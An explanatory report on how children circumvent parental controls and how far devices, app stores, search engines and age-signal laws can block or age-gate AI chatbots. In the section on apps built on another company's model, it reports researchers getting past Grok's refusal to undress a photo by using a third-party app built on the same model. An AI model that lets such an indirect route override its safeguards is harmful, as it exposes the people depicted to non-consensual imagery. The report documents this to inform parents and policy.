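### The parent's passcode

Every parental control has to let the parent change the settings, so anyone with the parent's passcode or sign-in can usually change them too. A child may guess the passcode or see the parent type it.

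Märchy, Vignati and Breitinger (2026), in *Effects of parental controls in the context of Digital Forensics*, found that a parent's credentials could lift some restrictions on a child's account. They tested Apple's, Google's and Microsoft's controls on 15 devices to see whether the controls hinder criminal investigators. On Android phones, the child account blocked Developer Mode, a setting that gives a connected computer deeper access to the phone. On the phone where they tried it, a parent could lift the block through the Family Link app on their own phone. On Windows computers, the child's account had no administrator rights, but entering the parent's PIN granted them.

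Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, a review of ways to establish users' ages, that parents who struggle with the controls sometimes ask their children to help configure them. A child who does the setup may well know the passcode afterwards. Lueks and colleagues also warn that parents may switch controls off under pressure from the child, which requires no technical skill. Reliable figures on how many children know the passcode are hard to find. In FamilyBond's forum data, disabling controls directly in the device's settings came up in 16.4% of bypass discussions. Some of those children probably had the passcode, while others may have had a device on which nobody had set one.

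### Bugs and settings left open

Märchy and colleagues tested seven Android phones, four iPhones and four identical Windows computers. They set up each device with a parent's account, loaded it with messages, photos and browsing history, and copied its data. Then they wiped it, set it up again as a child's device with the controls at their default levels, and repeated the process. They compared the two copies to find what the child settings had changed.

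The child settings stopped the researchers from turning on Developer Mode on the Android phones but not on the iPhones. When the researchers treated the phone's PIN as unknown, they extracted a full copy of the data from every phone, with or without the child settings, using professional tools that exploit known flaws or guess the PIN.

These results don't show that a child can remove an app limit. The researchers were trying to copy data, not open a blocked app, and they used forensic laboratory equipment that few 13-year-olds have. The iPhones also ran software that predates the iOS 27 revision of Screen Time. For parents, the more useful result is that an ordinary child account on Android or Windows withholds privileges that would make tampering easier.

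Gaps in what a control covers may matter more in daily life than flaws that take expert tools to exploit. Microsoft's activity reports list searches and websites from its own browser, Edge, but not from other browsers such as Firefox. A parent might see that a child used Firefox but not that the child spent that time on a chatbot's website.

Märchy and colleagues also list, but did not test, tricks that users describe online, including changing the birth date, altering a computer's clock, adding accounts and using accessibility features. In FamilyBond's data, 9.5% of bypass discussions mentioned tampering with the clock to reset a daily time limit. A software update can quickly block such a trick, so reports that it worked last year are weak evidence that it works now. It may still work, however, for families who put off updates or whose devices are too old to receive them.

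### False ages and extra accounts

Parental controls depend on the child account, so they may never apply to a child who sets up a phone as an adult or opens a second account that the parent doesn't manage. Apple does not let anyone change the birth date on the account of a child under 13, according to Märchy and colleagues, but that helps only if the original date was correct.

Most survey evidence on false ages concerns checks by websites and apps. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 UK children aged 11 to 17 conducted for the government in May 2026, reports that 39% had ever succeeded in getting round an age check and another 14% had tried and failed. The survey's definition of an age check included ticking a box or typing a birth date, as well as showing an identity document or having a tool estimate age from a face, so many of the successes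 were simple lies. Among children who had pretended to be someone old enough, 45% gave a false birth date, 11% used a parent's or relative's identification, and 6% used altered images or a disguise.

Other UK surveys found lower rates. In research by Internet Matters, 32% of children admitted getting round an age check, according to Newswav's *Some children are drawing on fake moustaches to bypass online age checks*. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* gives Ofcom's figure as 5%, though 16% thought they could do it. The children's ages and the survey dates differ somewhat, but the range from 5% to 39% is probably due more to what each survey counted as a bypass. A child who has typed a false birth year may not count that as a bypass unless the question mentions it.

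These rates reflect children's willingness to give a false age more than their ability to get past a phone's controls. They would apply more directly to a device that only asked its user for an age. YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram still did this at sign-up in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Measures to keep young children from accessing online platforms failing, says report* (2026).

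Stronger checks can fail too. One mother said her 12-year-old son passed a facial age check as a 15-year-old after drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil (Euronews, 2026). One in six parents in the Internet Matters research had helped their child get past an age check, and Lueks and colleagues point out that no method can stop an adult from setting up a device as their own and then giving it to a child.

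### VPNs and mobile data

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a device's internet traffic through another computer. This can hide the sites a child visits from a filter on a school or home network, and can make the device appear to be in another country. Switching to mobile data also avoids the filter. Neither would normally undo a limit that the phone itself enforces, such as a blocked app or a daily time allowance. A child can therefore use a VPN to get around a chatbot block on the home router much more easily than one set in Screen Time.

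Several UK surveys have asked children about VPNs. *Young people's use of VPNs* (2025), from the online-safety charity Childnet, reports a survey by the research firm Opinium. Ofcom and BMG Research asked similar questions, as did YouGov in a survey for the VPN Trust Initiative (2026), an industry group.

| Survey | Children asked | Have used a VPN | Have used one to get round controls or blocks |
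|---|---|---|---|
| Childnet, November 2025 | 2,018 aged 8 to 17 | 21% ever | About 3%, for parental controls |
| Ofcom, as cited by BMG Research | Aged 11 to 17 | 29% ever, 25% in the past six months | No figure |
| BMG Research, May 2026 | 2,299 aged 11 to 17 | 26% ever, 22% in the past three months | About 3%, for sites, apps or games blocked on a school or home network |
| VPN Trust Initiative, 2026 | 2,558 aged 11 to 17 | 14% in the past 12 months | 5%, for any circumvention, including parental controls and school blocks |

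Two of the figures in the last column are calculated from survey results. Childnet asked VPN users, "When you used a VPN, why did you use it?" and let them choose several answers. Getting round parental controls was one reason for 16% of users, or about 3% of all the children (0.21 × 0.16 = 0.034). In BMG Research's survey, 27% of VPN users wanted to reach particular websites, apps or games, and 40% of that group said a school or home network blocked those services. That is also about 3% of all the children (0.26 × 0.27 × 0.40 = 0.028).

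The surveys give different figures for how many children use VPNs, but the three that covered getting round controls or blocks all found that few children use VPNs for this. The industry group, which has a reason to play the problem down, found that only about 1% of children had used a VPN to reach content meant for older people, whereas BMG Research found that 7% had used one to reach age-restricted websites, apps or games. But the industry group's figure for getting round controls or blocks is the highest of the three, so its interest can't explain why all three are low.

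Parents are often involved in their children's VPN use. Among children who currently use a VPN, 43% told BMG Research that a parent pays for it, and a parent had helped set it up for 22%. Some families may be paying for a tool that weakens the filter on their own router. In both the Childnet and BMG Research surveys, the most common reasons children gave for using a VPN concerned privacy and safety, so a VPN on a child's phone is poor evidence that the child is evading a parent.

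New restrictions could still push children towards VPNs, though two surveys found no jump in children's use after UK rules made pornography sites run age checks in July 2025. Daily users of VPN apps roughly doubled to 1.5 million after the rules took effect, then fell to 900,000 by November, according to Ofcom figures that BMG Research cites. Of the child VPN users Childnet surveyed that November, 23% had started in the previous three months, compared with 21% who had started a year before. Internet Matters surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 that autumn and also found no rise.

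All these numbers depend on children admitting to something that may get them into trouble. For most of BMG Research's sample, a parent answered first and then passed the device to the child, who may have wondered whether the parent would read the answers. The Gambling Commission's *What do young people really know about Virtual Private Networks (VPNs)?* describes the list experiment, a method that can reduce this problem. In the usual version, each child says how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones. Half of the children get a list with the sensitive statement added, and the difference between the two groups' average counts is used to estimate how common the behaviour is. The Gambling Commission used the method in a survey of 1,020 children in spring 2026, and the same method would suit questions about parental controls just as well.

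### Advice on YouTube and TikTok

Children can find ways around controls in online videos. For *Security Advice for Parents and Children About Content Filtering and Circumvention* (2024), Elgedawy, Bissahoyo and colleagues ran 33 searches on both YouTube and TikTok in March 2023, worded as a parent or child might type them. They watched 839 videos and found 399 that dealt with filtering, monitoring or ways around them. Of these, 199 were aimed at children.

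The researchers judged that videos for children were more likely than videos for parents to give explicit steps (92% against 71%) but less likely to be accurate (77% against 91%). The videos for children had a median of 50,442 views, about nine times the median for parents' videos. Only three of the videos for children discussed the ethics of monitoring, and all three sided against parents. None explained the risks of getting round a filter.

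Most of the advice concerned networks and web filters. Common themes included VPNs, alternative networks and resetting school Chromebooks. Across the two platforms, 92 videos offered access to any web page the child wanted, while 17 dealt with time limits. The videos therefore most often address controls like a home filter that blocks a chatbot's website, although none of the searches mentioned AI.

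The study assessed the available advice but did not follow any child who tried it. A commenter on one VPN video with 111,000 views had written "blocked...". The researchers rated almost a quarter of the children's videos as falling short on accuracy, and three years of software updates have presumably made more of the advice obsolete. Most children may not need the videos anyway, because one child who finds a working method can teach a whole class. Children who had got round age checks told BMG Research that they learned mainly from friends, while 18% had learned from online videos.

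### Do correctly applied controls hold?

Lueks and colleagues rate the level of assurance from parental controls as "High (if enabled)", above their rating for tools that estimate age from a face or infer it from online behaviour. They argue that a child can get round a website's age check by using a VPN to appear to be in a country that doesn't require the check. Parental controls can stop the child from installing the VPN app, and a block on the phone applies wherever the phone appears to be.

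This is a good argument about how the controls work, but the review presents no test of it on children. It assumes that parents apply the controls correctly, and elsewhere it says that young users frequently learn to bypass restrictions. If "correctly" means that no gap remains, the claim is true by definition. A useful test would fix the setup in advance: the child's true birth date on the account, a passcode the child doesn't know, current software, and parental approval for every app. Researchers could then count how many children of each age reached a blocked chatbot within a month. The 2026 forensic experiments came close to this setup because they followed the manufacturers' recommended standards, but adults ran them for a different purpose.

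It's also unclear how many families would meet the condition. The ICO found that 91% of parents use some control or monitoring tool. Lueks and colleagues cite a report by the Family Online Safety Institute in which only about 47% of parents fully used the controls on their children's smartphones. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap between them doesn't exactly measure partial use, but it suggests that many children with parental controls don't have the setup the review describes.

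The ICO also commissioned interviews with 30 children and their parents. Turner reports that most of the parents found controls hard to maintain as their children grew older and discovered new ways around them. Parents in an earlier ICO interview study, *Children's data lives*, gave many examples of children bypassing controls.

A control that a child can break may still be useful if the parent finds out. Among children who had got round age checks, 39% told BMG Research that notifying their parents of an attempt might put them off in future, and 44% said the same of checks that were harder to beat or seemed more accurate. Only 12% said nothing would deter them. Parents often don't find out. In 14% of all the families surveyed, the child had got round an age check without the parent knowing.

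### Younger children and older teenagers

Teenagers appear much more likely than younger children to have got round an age check. In BMG Research's survey, 28% of 11- and 12-year-olds had done so, compared with 43% of those aged 13 to 15 and the same share of 16- and 17-year-olds. The share may level off partly because many services set their minimum age at 13, so older teenagers have fewer checks to get past.

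Independent use of VPNs rises with age. About 17% of 11- and 12-year-olds had used a VPN, and 24% of those users had set it up without help, or about 4% of the age group. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, 31% had used one and 46% of those had set it up themselves, or about 14% of the age group. Childnet found that 15% of 8- to 10-year-olds had used a VPN. If they follow the same pattern, few of them set it up without help.

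The ICO's 41% is an average over ages 8 to 17, so it probably overstates attempts among the youngest children and understates them among teenagers. The evidence is thin but fairly encouraging for a nine-year-old whose tablet allows only approved apps and sites. Getting past that setup would usually take the parent's passcode, an unmanaged account or a software flaw, and a child of that age is less likely to have the skill, or friends who can help, to find one. A determined 15-year-old is more likely to have both, and has more time to keep trying. Device controls will probably only delay that teenager, which may be enough to prevent a casual visit to a chatbot but not nightly use.

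Many older teenagers have few controls to bypass. Apple's default settings let a 15-year-old use most general-purpose chatbots. Some parents set no limits either: 22% of parents of 16- and 17-year-olds told BMG Research that they do not try to limit what their children do on their devices or online, compared with 2% of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds.

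## Whether a device can recognise and block AI wherever it appears

A parental control can work as designed and still leave a child with access to plenty of AI. Screen Time, Family Link and most filters restrict apps and websites by name, age rating or web address, none of which shows what software answers when the child types a question.

Blocking a single app does not block a general-purpose AI model, because other apps can use the same model. Its maker can sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send text or images to the model and receive a reply. A French revision app, a photo editor and a shop's help desk can all use the same model this way. Their requests usually pass through the app developer's own servers first, so a home filter that blocks ChatGPT's address won't stop them. Screen Time treats them as three unrelated apps,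 so a parent who wanted to block the model would have to find out which apps use it.

### A test of the two app stores

The best evidence on whether app stores can recognise what an AI app does comes from *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group. The group looked for apps that use AI to undress people in photos or put them into sexual videos. Apple and Google both ban these "nudify" apps from their stores.

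The researchers created four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy in the United States, two with Apple and two with Google. They left one account in each pair on default settings and turned on parental controls on the other, so that the boy could install only apps rated suitable for 13 and a parent's account had to approve every download and purchase. They then ran 14 searches from each account, downloaded the first 15 apps from each search, and tried the apps on AI-generated photos of women.

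*Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that four teen test accounts found 135 different apps that could sexualise an image. With parental controls on, 24 were available to the Apple account and 51 to the Google account. Without controls, the numbers were 61 and 47. Apple's controls cut the number of available apps by about 60% (1 − 24/61 = 0.61), perhaps by excluding those rated above 13. Google's controls did not appear to reduce the number, and the slightly higher figure with controls on probably reflects variation in search results.

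Blocking search words also had limited effect. Apple blocked five of the 14 terms and Google blocked four. Most of the others were ordinary phrases for editing photos and videos, and searching for them still led to the apps.

According to Radar Digital's *Apple and Google* (2026), the researchers used the parent accounts to approve apps whose ratings made them available to a 13-year-old, as a parent who trusts the ratings would. The test therefore did not show a child getting round a parent, but it did show that the ratings were unreliable. Some apps that produced nude images had ratings for children as young as 4 or 9. Others offered sexual features only to paying subscribers, so even a parent who tried the free version first could have missed them. When the researchers bought such features with gift cards, the parent accounts received no alert. Apple said those purchases should have required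 approval and that it was investigating.

By 28 September, Apple had removed 25 of the apps and Google six, but the apps kept working on the test phones because removing an app from a store prevents new downloads without deleting the copies children already have. Stores also have to keep removing such apps. The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April 2026, had already found 31 of them rated suitable for minors. It was the group's second investigation that year, and both companies removed apps after each.

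Apple replied that it prohibits nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after its review, a tactic it calls "bait-and-switch". It also disputed that some of the apps were nudify apps, describing them as conventional editing tools with legitimate uses. Google said it does not allow apps that undress people, and that it had suspended violating apps and restricted related search terms.

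Apple's objection has some force. Some of the 135 apps could only put a person in a bikini or lingerie, and the Tech Transparency Project did not say how many could produce full nudity. Its totals of 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue cover everything people do with these apps, most of which may be harmless. Campaigners have sometimes overlooked this. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, presents the $3.9 billion as money that Apple and Google made from nudify apps. The test also did not measure how many teenagers use the apps. But even if the count of apps were much smaller, apps with a banned function would still have passed review with ratings for children.

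Apple changed its rules on 16 October, three days before the findings came out. According to Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a page of notices to developers, apps must now prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. Apple describes a separate rule, on apps that change after approval, as clarifying a long-standing ban. Sherman, a campaigner for the feminist group UltraViolet Action, calls the change "the floor, not the ceiling". Since Apple already prohibited these apps, its effect will depend mostly on enforcement. Apple says it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers last year, which gives an idea of the volume its reviewers handle.

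A few weeks later, the magazine Wired reported a larger case. It found that more than 400 linked apps had passed review as workout coaches, tutors and pet-photo editors, then unlocked sexual and violent deepfake tools (summarised in Komando, 2026, *400 harmless-looking apps were hiding deepfake tools*). A tutoring app is the kind of app a careful parent would approve. Asking the parent again after a significant change would help only if the store knew about the change, which these developers were hiding.

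Nudify apps are unusually hard to detect because their makers have a reason to deceive the store. The maker of a homework helper has no such reason and may advertise the AI in the app's name. If a store asked every developer whether their app contains a general-purpose chatbot, most would probably answer honestly, and parents could then block such apps as a group. The test shows only that stores can't be relied on to find apps whose developers are dishonest.

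### What an age rating measures

According to Apple's *Set an app age rating*, developers fill in a questionnaire about their app's content, capabilities and any controls, stating how often each type of content appears. Apple converts the answers into a rating, which developers can raise if they think it is too low. Google's spokesman told the Tech Transparency Project in April that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings in Google's app store. The project says those ratings also rely on developers' descriptions of their own apps.

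The content of a film or game is mostly fixed before anyone buys it, so it makes sense to ask how often sexual or violent material appears. With a chatbot, that depends on the user. One child may go a year without seeing any, while another asks for it on the first evening. Apple told developers to consider all of an app's features, "including AI assistants and chatbot functionality", when they estimate frequency, 9to5Mac reported. A developer's honest estimate can still be wrong for both children.

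Apple's newer questions for developers cover what an app can do. Since 16 November 2026, developers have had to declare whether an app includes a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content, and Apple gives such apps a minimum rating of 18+. The deadline for declarations for all apps is 12 January 2027. Asking about features suits AI better, because a developer can say whether a companion feature exists without guessing how people will use it. A parent who limits a child to apps rated 13+ would then exclude honestly declared romantic companions without knowing their names.

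General-purpose chatbots are harder to rate. A rating low enough for a 13-year-old allows everything the chatbot does, including writing essays and discussing a user's love life. An 18+ rating would stop a 16-year-old from using it to revise chemistry.

### An approval request that worked

Approval requests don't depend on a correct rating if the parent looks at what the child wants to download. In *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on*, Redeker (2026) describes a case from about two years earlier. Her daughter, then about 7, saw an advertisement for an AI friend app while playing a marble-rolling game. She tapped download, and the iPad sent a request to her mother's phone. The girl then went upstairs to ask in person, saying, "Mom, I can talk to it about my day when you're not around."

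Redeker refused and explained that the friend was a computer with no feelings. The control worked as intended. It stopped the download, notified the parent and led to a conversation. Redeker needed no technical knowledge of AI, only to know that she didn't want her daughter to have an artificial friend.

The advertisement reached the girl inside a game that her mother had already approved, and no setting had blocked it. The iPads had already caused arguments and an unwanted $80 subscription, but Redeker says she took them away because of the episode with the AI friend. She now runs an advice platform for parents, so she is not a typical parent. Her experience shows that approval requests can work well when the child is young, the AI is in a separate app and the parent reads the request, but one family's case can't show how often they succeed.

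Many other routes to AI involve no download, so they trigger no such request.

### The browser and the search page

Parents can block a chatbot's website by name or allow only approved sites, and Ask to Browse has made the second option less work. Both settings apply to the whole site. Canva, for example, is a design site that children use for posters and presentations, but it also has AI image tools. A parent who approves Canva for a school project usually allows those tools too.

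Some browsers have their own AI features, and the settings for these vary by browser. Tech Lockdown, a company that offers blocking tools, says that Family Link can turn off AI features only in Chrome and only while the child is signed in. It also says that Macs have no single setting that turns off AI everywhere. The company benefits if built-in controls look incomplete, but these claims fit how the controls work, since each firm mainly provides switches for its own products.

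Search is the most important gap, because AI summaries in search results are the form of AI that most children have used. Google shows these summaries, called AI Overviews, above many results, and since May 2026 they have included a box for follow-up questions, as Common Sense Media's *Google Search* describes. Typing in the box opens AI Mode, a chatbot inside the search engine. Attaching a photo or file to any search also opens it. A child can therefore go from an ordinary search to a chatbot by asking one follow-up question, without opening a new app or website.

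Google offers parents no documented setting that removes AI answers from a child's search results but keeps the ordinary links. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) reviewed the settings for a child's account and found controls for explicit results, recommendations, activity history and access to Search itself, but none for AI answers. Parents can block Google altogether, which also removes the links, or switch the child to a browser or search engine that does not show AI answers by default. The child can also choose Google's "Web" view, which shows only links, but Common Sense Media's *How to Help Kids Stay Safe with Google's AI Search* (2026) notes that it has to be selected again for every search, so it depends on the child wanting to avoid AI.

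By contrast, Google says a child under 13 with a supervised account can't use Gemini, its separate chatbot, until a parent enables it, and the parent can turn it off again in Family Link at any time. AI Mode uses the same Gemini models, according to The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google’s AI Search poses an “unacceptable risk”*. A parent can therefore turn off the Gemini chatbot while the same models remain available in the search box.

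If parents block ChatGPT to stop a child from copying homework, the child can get the same service from Google's search engine. Between May and July 2026, Common Sense Media tested Google's AI search features on supervised accounts for an 11-year-old and unsupervised accounts for a 15-year-old. It submitted 180 maths and essay assignments to AI Mode, which returned a complete answer, ready to hand in, every time. It found no meaningful difference between the two ages.

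Google disputed the wider study, which also covered how the features respond to children in crisis. It told Axios (*Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*, 2026) and other outlets that the researchers had used contrived queries that don't reflect how people search. That may well be a fair criticism of how often the study found dangerous answers, but it has little bearing on homework, since students commonly give assignments to chatbots, and none on whether parents have a switch to turn the features off.

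### Assistants inside social and messaging apps

Meta AI appears inside Instagram and WhatsApp, and Snapchat has a chatbot called My AI, so teenagers who have these apps can use an AI assistant without downloading a separate app. In the Pew survey that Engadget covered, 63% of American teenagers used Instagram, 55% used Snapchat and 24% used WhatsApp.

Screen Time and Family Link can block WhatsApp or limit the time a child spends in it, but neither has a separate control for the app's AI assistant, which appears among the child's conversations with friends. For a teenager whose football team organises its matches on WhatsApp, blocking the app to remove the chatbot would do far more harm than good.

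Only an app's maker can offer a control that turns off the AI without blocking the whole app. In 2024, Snap introduced one that lets parents stop My AI from replying to their child. In October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off teenagers' private chats with its AI characters, but said that its general assistant would remain available. A parent who wants to block AI inside apps has to find the setting in each app, if there is one.

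### Assistants in the operating system

Device controls are most precise when the AI belongs to the company that makes the operating system. Apple says parents can use Screen Time to separately block its Writing Tools, its image-making features and the extension that connects Siri to ChatGPT. On iPhones, these features require at least an iPhone 15 Pro, so a child with an older model doesn't have them.

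These switches matter more now that the built-in assistant is a chatbot. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Adds New Parental Controls* (2026) links to a May report on Apple's plans to give Siri its own app and a chat interface that could compete with ChatGPT. Apple already blocks the new version for children under 13, and a parent can block it for a teenager with one setting, provided the account lists the correct age.

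The line between the assistant and other apps is blurring, however. Apple is testing a system that lets any developer connect an app to Siri, so that a user can ask Siri to find something in the app or do something in it. Apple expects to accept such apps into its store in spring 2027. If a parent has blocked an AI app, its functions should also disappear from Siri, since an app that won't open ought not to work through an assistant either. Apple has not yet published the full terms, so it is unclear whether they will.

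On Android, the Gemini switch in Family Link does a similar job. It is more dependable for younger children than for teenagers. Google lets users aged 13 to 17 manage their own accounts or choose whether to accept parental supervision, and parents cannot use the switch without supervision.

### School devices, school software and friends' phones

A parent usually can't change the settings on a school laptop. The school's administrator can turn off Gemini and enforce filtering of explicit search results, but has no more control than a parent over the AI features in Google Search. Schools cannot disable those features without blocking Google entirely, according to The Next Web. Google is the default search engine on many school-issued Chromebooks.

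Schools also supply AI deliberately. Common Sense Media found that 38% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI learning tools such as Khanmigo, a tutor for school subjects, and 34% had used AI writing assistants such as Grammarly. Among 16- and 17-year-olds who use AI, 55% had used a writing assistant. One child, asked what adults may not know about AI, answered, "You can use it even on school-distributed devices." A parent could ask the school to restrict a tool, but that would mean changing a lesson a teacher has planned around it.

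A friend's phone has whatever controls the friend's parents have set, which may be none. Some settings belong to the child's account and apply on any device where the child signs in, but a child who borrows a phone briefly has no reason to sign in. Google applies no child protections when someone uses its search engine signed out or through an adult's account, according to Common Sense Media's advice to parents. No survey cited here measures how much AI use happens on friends' phones. A borrowed phone probably suits a quick question or a shared joke better than a long private conversation, since the friend will want it back and may read the conversation.

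### Apps built on another company's model

Blocking a well-known chatbot can leave its model available through other apps. In the Tech Transparency Project's April investigation, researchers asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress a woman in a photo, and Grok's own app refused. They then tried an unrelated app from a developer in Tokyo, which displayed a notice that xAI might process the images, and it produced the picture.

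The developer said he had "no idea" that Grok could produce such extreme content, and tightened the app's settings. He kept using Grok in the app, but changed the app's name and raised its rating from 16+ to 18+. Blocking the Grok app would not have blocked this one. A parent who had blocked the Tokyo app by name might have had to recognise it under its new name, although a block tied to the store's internal identifier would normally still work.

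The safeguards in this case depended partly on how each developer had set up the model. So even if the stores published which model an app uses, parents could not tell from that how the app behaves.

Parents can control these apps as they would any other, by requiring approval for every download and refusing anything they don't recognise. This works for as long as they are willing to check. A rule that blocks only ChatGPT, Gemini and a few other well-known apps leaves the rest available.

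### Models that run on the phone

An on-device model runs on the phone's own processor, so the questions and answers never cross the network. A home network filter therefore cannot block it, and turning off the Wi-Fi does not stop it.

Phones already run such models. Since 2025, Apple has let developers build features on the small model that comes with Apple Intelligence, and free apps on both iPhone and Android let users download an open model and chat with it offline. The most capable features still rely on data centres. Apple lists the new Siri, advanced photo editing and its image generator among the features that use models on its servers, so a network filter could in principle still affect them. A child who wants help with an essay will also usually get a better answer from a large online model than from one that fits in a phone's memory.

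Apple and Google could most easily control apps that use the model built into the operating system, because the operating system runs that model and could check the child's settings first. An app that includes its own model is much harder to identify because it contains a large file of numbers and code that multiplies them, as many photo and translation apps do. For now, parents can only approve or refuse the app that runs the model. This works on a locked-down phone but much less well on a computer where the child can install software freely.

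### The chance that something stays open

With this many routes, even good controls add up to a leaky system. Suppose a child has five routes to AI, and a parent's controls close each with probability 0.9. If the routes are independent, the chance that all five are closed is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.59. The chance that at least one stays open is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or about 41%.

If a parent has a 90% chance of closing each route to AI, and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one stays open is 41% with five routes and 57% with eight. To have a 90% chance of closing all five, the parent would need about a 98% chance of closing each one.

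It is not realistic to assume that the controls fail independently, because one parent sets up most of them. A parent who knows about Family Link's Gemini switch has probably also restricted the browser, while a parent who has never opened the settings has probably done neither. One mistake can also make several controls fail. If a child's account has an adult birth date, for example, the age ratings, the Gemini switch and the minimum age for Siri may all stop working.

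These links usually make it more likely that a given child has every route closed. With each of the five routes closed for 90% of children, the share of children with at least one open route must be between 10% and 50%. It would be 10% if the same children had all five routes open, and 50% if no child had more than one open.

In a more realistic mixture, half of parents are careful and close each route with probability 0.99, while the other half manage 0.81, so the average is still 0.9. At least one route is then open for about 5% of children in the careful homes and 65% in the others, or 35% overall. That is not far below 41%, but nearly all the risk is now in the less careful homes. Better defaults would help those homes more than extra settings that only careful parents will find.

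The 0.9 probability of closing each route is the weaker assumption. Parents who let a child use Google can't turn off its AI answers, so the probability of closing that route is zero, and at least one route stays open whatever happens to the other four. The same applies to a school laptop that the parent can't configure. Today's device controls can't keep a child from all general-purpose AI in any home that keeps ordinary web search.

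### Blocking the services children use most

Few parents need to block every way of reaching AI. Most children's AI use goes through a handful of services, and a child who uses AI casually may not look for another when the usual one stops working. On this view, the number of ways left open matters less than how much children use each one.

The usage figures support this argument. The table combines Pew's survey results for 13- to 17-year-olds, as Engadget reported them, with answers to Common Sense Media's question about which AI tool children use most.

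| Service | American teenagers who use it, autumn 2025 | AI users aged 9 to 17 who name it as their main AI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 59% | 40% |
| Google | 23% (Gemini) | 24% (Gemini, search summaries and other tools) |
| Meta AI | 20% | 2% (all social media assistants) |
| Microsoft Copilot | 14% | 2% |
| Character.AI | 9% | No separate figure |
| Claude | 3% | 1% |

ChatGPT is well ahead on both measures. In Pew's survey, 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT and 64% used any chatbot, so about nine in ten chatbot users used ChatGPT. Two settings on a child's phone, one blocking the ChatGPT app and one blocking its website, will interrupt many children's main AI habit.

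Many of them could switch easily, because the average chatbot user was already using about two of these services. The six shares in Pew's column add up to 128%, and 64% of teenagers used chatbots (128/64 = 2). Assistants in social media are particularly convenient substitutes. A fifth of teenagers had used Meta AI, but only 2% of young AI users named any social media assistant as their main AI. Most children could use ChatGPT freely at the time, and that 2% could rise if their parents blocked ChatGPT.

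Google is a larger obstacle because parents cannot turn off the AI summaries in its search results. ChatGPT and Google's tools together are the main AI for 64% of young users, and Google's share includes those summaries. Casual users are also the most likely to accept whatever AI appears in front of them. Blocking ChatGPT may therefore reduce their long conversations with AI but barely affect their use of it for quick answers and homework help.

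Blocking an app by name is more useful when the search box can't easily replace the app. A companion app gives a child a particular character and a history of shared conversations, which the child can't simply pick up again in Google. It also has its own name and store page, and under Apple's new rules it should be rated 18+ if it is sexual or romantic. The ordinary app block is therefore a reasonable tool for a parent worried mainly about an artificial friend or partner, but a poor one for a parent worried about homework.

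## Whether an age signal from the device can reach the AI service

To block AI, a device has to recognise it. An age signal would avoid that problem because the device would send the user's age bracket to every app, and the company behind the app would apply suitable limits. These would include limits on what a chatbot writes, which a phone cannot impose.

An age signal works only if someone enters the child's true age, the age bracket reaches the AI company wherever the child opens the chatbot, and the company then treats minors differently. Texas and California have both passed laws that depend on age signals, but they differ on who checks the age and what happens next.

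### From account setup to the app

California's version is simpler. Its Digital Age Assurance Act became law in 2025 as AB 1043, and legislators amended it in 2026 with AB 1856. The signed text is on a bill-tracking site, in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026). When someone sets up an account on a phone, tablet or computer, the operating system must ask a parent or adult user for the age or birth date of the device's primary user. It converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When the user downloads an app and opens it, the developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store. The developer receives the bracket but not the birth date.

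A developer that receives the age bracket is legally considered to know the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. Many rules on children's data and safety apply only when a company knows that a user is a child, so companies could previously avoid those rules by not finding out users' ages.

Apple and Google already offer developers interfaces for this. Through Apple's Declared Age Range API, an app specifies an age, such as 18, and receives an age range for the user. In *Guidance on implementing Declared Age Range API in response to Texas SB2420*, one developer planned to check that the user had agreed to share an age, that the bottom of the range met the app's age rating, and that the age was not just self-declared. The last check is possible because, according to iClarified, Apple's response also indicates how the age was established. An AI company could therefore trust a verified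 age more than a self-declared one.

An app calls Google's equivalent while it is running, according to Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*. For a child under parental supervision, Google's *Understand age signals responses* says the response can include, besides an age, whether a parent has approved the app's latest significant change, the effective date of the most recently approved change, and an identifier for the child's copy of the app. Google uses the identifier to notify the developer if the parent later withdraws approval.

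Neither interface changes the chatbot. Google's *Play Age Signals overview* makes developers responsible for complying with the law. If a company receives an age range of "13 to 15" and does nothing, the child still gets the adult version.

### Texas: verified ages and compulsory approval

SB 2420, the Texas App Store Accountability Act, requires age checks and a parent's consent for a minor's app downloads and in-app purchases. Developers must also state which age groups their apps suit (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). The law was due to start on 1 January 2026, but Judge Pitman blocked it with an injunction in December 2025.

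On 28 May 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the injunction, finding that Texas would probably show that Pitman was wrong to block the law, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. A technology trade association and a Texas student group then asked the Supreme Court to step in. Justice Samuel Alito denied both requests on 6 July in one-sentence orders, as ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026) reported. The orders did not address whether the law is constitutional, but they left Texas free to enforce it until the Fifth Circuit rules on the appeal. The trade association expected a hearing in early August.

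Apple applies the Texas rules to accounts created in the state from 4 June 2026. Adults must confirm that they are 18 or older to use certain features. Anyone younger must belong to a Family Sharing group with Ask to Buy switched on, and parents can't switch it off. This requirement is a big change for older teenagers, who under Apple's ordinary defaults can install most chatbots without asking anyone. Every account's age range also goes to developers automatically.

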